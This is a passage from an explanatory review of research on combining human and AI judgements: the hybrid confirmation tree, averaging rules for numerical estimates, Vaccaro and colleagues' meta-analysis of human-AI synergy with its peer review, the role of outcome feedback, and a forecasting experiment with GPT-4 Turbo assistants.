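People could also judge each case without seeing any AI output. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also sees no advice, breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

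Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing data rather than in a live experiment. They used ten sets of yes-or-no decisions, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was a deepfake or whether an offender would be rearrested. For each case they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

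The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in individual sets and 4.45 points overall. The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the AI contradicts the first person | Share of all cases | With AI advice | With the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | Person accepts its answer in 34% | Second person sides with it in 71% |
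| The AI is wrong | 13% | Person rejects its answer in 80% | Second person sides against it in 47% |

People who see advice mostly stick to their first answer, whether the AI is right or wrong. The second person has no first answer to defend, so the tree gains about 7.8 points from accepting more correct answers and loses about 4.3 from accepting more wrong ones. This net gain accounts for most of its advantage. The gain exceeds the loss because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Accepting more of the AI's answers would make results worse if the AI were wrong more often than right when it disagreed with people.

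The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the people with AI advice worked alone. A fairer test would give both procedures a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving experts for the tie-breaks, because a skilled second person helps a great deal. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the tree was 17 points better than AI advice with a highly accurate tie-breaker and about a point worse with an inaccurate one.

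A majority vote can also be less accurate than a good AI alone. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If their errors were independent, the tree would be right about 70% of the time. If all three voters were right 75% of the time, again with independent errors, the tree would reach 84%, which is synergy because it beats each voter alone. The tree is therefore suited to people and AI systems of similar accuracy.

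### A rule for combining numbers

The tree has only been tried on yes-or-no decisions. A similar procedure for numerical estimates would collect estimates from a person and an AI independently and combine them by a fixed rule, most simply by averaging. The closest evidence is the earlier calculation that Zhang's students at Berkeley would have scored better if they had given the chatbot's advice the same weight on every question.

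Two numerical estimates are almost never equal, so a rule based on agreement needs a margin, such as the 10% that Bo and colleagues used. The case for bringing in a second person when the first person and the AI disagree is less obvious. A wide gap is a reason to ask for help only if some jars are harder than others, because wide gaps will then be more common on the hard ones. If the person's and the AI's errors are unbiased, follow a bell curve and are of the same typical size on every jar, the average of the two estimates is just as accurate when they are 200 beans apart as when they are 5 apart, so a second person is equally useful on every jar. In practice some jars probably are harder, but a company would have to check this against past results.

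The rule for combining three estimates also affects accuracy. Taking the middle one is the numerical version of a majority vote, and it protects against a wild guess. With estimates of 300, 500 and 420 for the jar of 450, the middle one misses by 30 and the average by about 43. But errors cancel less when taking the middle estimate than when averaging. If all three estimators typically miss by 30 and their errors are independent, the middle estimate typically misses by 20.1 and the average of all three by 17.3. The average of just two misses by 21.2, so a third estimate adds little when taking the middle one, unless some guesses are wild.

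Equal weights, like the tree, need no past data. But when the AI is much more accurate than the person, averaging does worse than copying the AI. For the earlier pair, whose typical errors were 40 and 20 beans and whose error correlation was 0.3, copying the AI beat averaging by almost 5 beans. A company therefore needs at least a record of how its staff and the AI have done on the same items, and with a long enough record it can estimate the best weight. The company could also use the record to find steady biases. If staff undercounted by 20% on average, as participants did with the chickpeas and jellybeans, a rule could scale up their estimates before combining them with the AI's.

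Finally, people may change the estimates they report if they know how these will be combined with the AI's. A participant who believes that a jar holds 380 beans, and expects the AI to say 500, can make a simple average come out at 380 by reporting 260. Agarwal and colleagues give this kind of strategic reporting as a reason for excluding from their design any system that collects people's judgements first and then combines them with the AI's. Paying people for the accuracy of their own estimates, rather than the combined one, would remove most of the incentive to misreport, but it would not help with a manager who cares more about the final forecast than about the bonus.

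## What do the pooled results say about when combining helps or hurts?

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments to find out when people working with an AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. In most of these experiments, participants chose between options, so the few with numerical answers need separate analysis.

### How an experiment got into the pool

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper had to report an original experiment in which people and an AI worked on a task together, with scores for the people alone, the AI alone and the combination. It also had to include enough detail to calculate how much scores varied within each condition. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met these criteria. Those papers contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many tested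 several kinds of advice or scored performance in several ways.

For each effect, the benchmark for synergy is the better average score, human alone or AI alone. If people miss by 40 beans without advice and the AI misses by 20, the researchers compare people with advice to the AI's 20. Ferrario's stricter standard instead uses the better answer on each item.

Using the higher of two measured scores as the benchmark inflates it slightly, because a score can be high by luck. If people and an AI are truly equally good, and an experimenter measures the people's score on a group of 50, picking the higher score raises the benchmark by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. This is too little to explain the results below, and the effect is even smaller when one party is clearly better.

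### The average result

The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a condition, with a slight correction for small samples. If participants' average errors in a jar experiment have a standard deviation of 20 beans, a g of −0.23 means people with advice miss by 4.6 more beans on average than the benchmark does.

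Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI combinations did slightly worse than the better of human alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did better than people alone, a medium to large gain (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). Leaving out any one experiment or paper kept the first estimate between −0.28 and −0.19. The second may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the first comparison.

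This benchmark is only a realistic alternative if someone knows whether the human or the AI is better. A company that has never measured its staff or its AI doesn't know this and could pick the wrong one. The combination outperformed the worse of the two with a g of 1.14. On these figures, combining does slightly worse than the better one alone and much better than the worse one alone, so on average it beats choosing between them by coin toss.

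The effects also vary widely around the average. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning the combination beat both the human and the AI working alone. Almost 98% of the variation in all 370 effects comes from real differences between experiments and conditions rather than from chance in who took part. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for features of the experiments that go with gains or losses.

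| Effects | Number | Combination against the better of the two | Combination against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 0.56 (0.40 to 0.72) |
| Choice among several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.88) |
| Numerical answers | 24 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) | 0.91 (0.62 to 1.21) |
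| Open-ended answers | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

### Deciding, creating and giving a number

Vaccaro and colleagues separate decision tasks from creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average g was −0.27 across the 336 effects from decision tasks and 0.19 across the 34 from creation tasks. The difference is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could be zero.

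They suggest that creation tasks leave more room to share the work. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then picks an answer. Three of the pooled experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lai and colleagues, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote unaided. The average over the three experiments was a g of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work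 in advance helps or hurts.

Numerical estimates count as decisions in this scheme. The main article describes decision tasks as choices from a finite set of options, but the coding rules in its supplement add "providing a numerical value". The pool includes house-price estimates. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, lists demand forecasting among the tasks where human-AI teams often did worse than the AI alone.

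Only 24 of the 370 effects (6%) come from numerical answers. They show the largest loss against the benchmark, which is the better of the person or the AI working alone, and the largest gain over people alone. The interval for that loss does not overlap those for choices among several categories or for open-ended answers, but it does overlap the one for yes-or-no answers. People with numerical advice therefore seem to do no better against the benchmark than people with yes-or-no advice, and possibly worse.

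In almost all of the 24 numerical cases, the AI alone was probably better than people alone. The combination had a g of −0.77 against the AI, nearly the same as its −0.81 against the better of the two, and a g of 0.91 against people alone, the same as against the worse of the two. The numerical results therefore mostly describe what happens when a person gets advice from a better estimator, and they don't show that numerical advice is harder to use. The size of g also depends on how much participants' scores vary. A loss of 5 beans is a g of −0.25 if the scores have a standard deviation of 20 beans but −0.5 if it is 10, so a more negative g need not mean a larger loss of accuracy.

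By these two figures, people with advice fall a little more than halfway from unaided people to the AI, as expected from a typical weight of advice. In the earlier example, where a person misses by 40 beans and an AI by 20, moving 40% of the way to the advice closes 12.5 beans of the 20-bean gap between their errors.

### Who is better alone

The clearest pattern in the pooled results is that combining helped when people alone were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. In the first group, the combination beat both, with an average g of 0.46. In the second, it did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. The human is by definition the better of the two in the first group, so the 0.46 should match the 0.40 in the last row of the table. They differ because they come from separate models fitted to all the data. When Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed the first group by itself, both came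 out at 0.39, and the loss in the other group was −0.53.

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which participants chose answers rather than estimating numbers. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%.

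A rough calculation supports their reading of this example. Suppose people and the AI make errors independently, and the final answer is always either the person's or the AI's. In the bird task, people with advice must then have chosen correctly in about 86% of their disagreements with the AI, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. In the review task, they would have chosen correctly in about 60% of disagreements, compared with 69% if they had always copied the AI.

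With numerical estimates, the same reversal can happen without any such skill. For example, a person might always move 40% of the way to the AI's advice, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors and the AI's. If the person typically misses by 20 beans and the AI by 30, the final estimate typically misses by 19.3, which beats both. If the person misses by 30 and the AI by 20, the final estimate misses by 21.8, which is worse than the AI alone. Staying closer to their own estimate gives the AI nearly the right weight when the person is the better estimator, but too little when the AI is better.

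The average of a person's estimate and an AI's can be more accurate than either, because their errors can cancel. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a simple average of human and AI could not explain their findings because it could never beat both, but that is true only of an average of their scores. The AI did better than people in almost all the numerical effects in the pool, so these effects offer little evidence on whether people who are better than the AI gain from its estimates.

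Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy, and neither did using experts as participants. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11, a small and uncertain gain, in papers from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see possible progress in this but note that it is slow compared with the progress of AI itself.

### What the reviewers objected to

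Nature Human Behaviour published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies in its *Peer Review Information*. The first manuscript was very different from the published paper. It proposed a ratio for measuring human-AI performance, applied it to 25 papers, and added experiments in which people wrote web code with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

One reviewer objected that papers from a single year and one coding task were too narrow a basis. Another wanted the GPT-3 experiment replaced with an analysis of which studies find synergy and which do not. The researchers expanded the review to 74 papers and replaced the experiment with that analysis. The comparisons by task and relative skill come from this revision. A later reviewer asked them to split the results for both augmentation and synergy by whether the human or the AI was better alone, and they added this to the supplement.

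The same reviewer who had wanted the experiment cut also questioned the term "weak synergy", pointing out that Google and Word make people better at their work too, though nobody would call that synergy. The researchers replaced the term with "augmentation". The objection helps in interpreting the 0.64, which shows that AI advice is a helpful tool but not that the person adds anything to it.

A third reviewer doubted that averages were the right measure. The reviewer argued that institutions keep people involved in medicine or bail decisions because they fear rare, serious errors, and average performance doesn't show whether people catch them. Suppose an AI misses by 10 beans on 99 jars and by 500 on the last, while a person with its advice misses by 15 on every jar. The AI's average error is 14.9 beans and the person's is 15, so the combination shows no synergy, even though it avoided the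 one large error.

In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues added a recommendation that researchers account for the seriousness of different errors in their measures, and said comparing the combination with the human alone also suits high-stakes work. Neither change shows whether people in the 106 experiments caught rare errors. The results therefore apply to average performance, and the reviewer's point stands for decisions in which one large error matters more than many small ones.

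### Learning from feedback

The pooled experiments may also have given people little chance to learn how to use the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that the typical experiment had one session, no practice trials and 30 items, and never revealed the right answers. Only 114 of the 370 effects come from the sequential procedure, in which people first answer alone.

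Ten of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer during the main task. Berger and colleagues compared the 98 effects from these conditions with the other 272, using the same benchmark and a statistical method that accounts for publication bias.

| Effects | Number without and with feedback | g without feedback | g with feedback | Estimated difference |
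|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 272 and 98 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | 148 and 24 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Synergy was higher in studies with feedback, but Berger and colleagues note that the evidence for this overall difference is weak. The evidence is stronger among studies that provided explanations, where those without feedback showed a clear loss and those with feedback showed a gain that was not clearly different from zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

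People may need both to see how a model works and to learn the actual outcome. In the apartment study, participants with a clear model could see how much it added for each bathroom. If they had then learned what an apartment with too many bathrooms sold for, they could have corrected the model the next time. Without the sale price, seeing the model's arithmetic may only make its prediction look well founded.

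However, these comparisons are between studies, and none of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, such as ones on which people and AI are equally good, and those would show more synergy even without feedback. When Berger and colleagues added the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined to the analysis, one at a time, the results pointed the same way in all 12 models. This makes it less likely that any one of those features is responsible, but several acting together, or a feature nobody coded, still could be.

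The evidence with feedback is also concentrated, with at least 36 of the 98 effects coming from a single paper in which people judged beer and Amazon reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Berger and colleagues count 172 effects as having explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues list 142, so the boundary between the groups is somewhat uncertain.

The re-analysis offers only a hint about estimation. The tasks with feedback include predicting reoffending, screening baggage, sorting recyclables and classifying images, and none of those listed seems to ask for a quantity. Berger and colleagues also examined three data sets that record every trial, and found that participants learned over time to side with a better AI when they had informative signals, but not otherwise. Most papers report only an average over all trials, which mixes early mistakes with later skill, so Berger and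 colleagues think their estimates may understate what feedback can do.

### Forecasting with a language model

The pooled studies go up to June 2023, before most experiments with modern chatbots. Few of the studies in the 2026 follow-up on generative AI measured how well the AI did alone, and a large forecasting experiment didn't measure this either.

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited people online and asked them to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of the year. The analysis in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) covers 991 participants, who could chat with an assistant as they worked. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three:

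- The careful assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", one of the exceptionally accurate people whom earlier forecasting tournaments had identified.
- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before.
- The control assistant was a weaker, older model with instructions not to forecast at all.

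The researchers measured each person's error on each of six questions, capped the most extreme errors, divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors, and averaged the results across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. The two GPT-4 Turbo assistants reduced error by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them was not significant.

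The researchers also asked each GPT-4 Turbo assistant directly for its own forecasts.

| Quantity | Careful assistant alone, off by | Biased assistant alone, off by | People's error, control | People's error, careful | People's error, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% | 471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
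| Bitcoin computing power | 49% | 57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | 55% | 322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar-rouble exchange rate | 15% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The careful assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions, yet people with the biased assistant made smaller errors on three of them. On the flights question, the biased assistant was off by 46% when the researchers asked it directly, but the people who used it did better than either other group. They evidently did not just copy that forecast. They may have asked for different things, received different answers or ignored it.

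This experiment doesn't test synergy. The assistants' errors are in percent and the participants' are in standard deviations, so the columns can't be compared directly. Asking an assistant a single direct question is also a poor measure of what it told hundreds of people in conversation. The experiment doesn't strictly test augmentation either, because everyone had a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues preferred a weak chatbot to none because people without one might have rushed through the questions. They thought the weak chatbot gave little advantage over working alone, which is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

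The size of the gain also depends on how the researchers treated extreme errors. Before they limited these errors, the groups' average errors differed by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. They had planned to limit them only in the control group, but extended this to all three groups after seeing the problem. The comparison between the two assistants depended on a single question, about Bitcoin. Without it, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

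Few of the later estimation experiments described above allow a full test either. In the chickpea and jellybean experiment and the city forecasting experiment, the researchers set the recommended numbers themselves, so there was no real AI to beat. Introzzi's price experiment found augmentation but no synergy.

Fu and Hanaki's experiment on AI-written news appears to show synergy. After students saw GPT-4's estimates, their final estimates were closer to the truth than both their initial estimates and GPT-4's. But they beat GPT-4 by only 1.3 points, and there were only 45 students, so a repeat could easily give a different result. The result fits the pooled pattern, since the students and GPT-4 were almost equally accurate.

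Whether a forecaster can expect a similar gain depends on whether the human or the AI is now better alone, and this has been changing. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2023 tournament in which GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median of a human crowd, and not significantly better than uniform random guessing. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares newer models with experienced forecasters on 464 questions and suggests that the best models could match the average person on a forecasting site. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) calls the evidence mixed, because some researchers report models near or above human level while human experts were still well ahead in a public tournament. By October 2026, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute for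 the claim that AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

These comparisons use different human baselines. A model that loses to experts or to a crowd's median may still beat the typical individual, and Schoenegger and colleagues tested ordinary people recruited online. The AI is increasingly likely to forecast better than such people. If the pattern from the 106 experiments holds for them, they will still gain from the AI's advice but will more often do worse than if they had copied its forecast.
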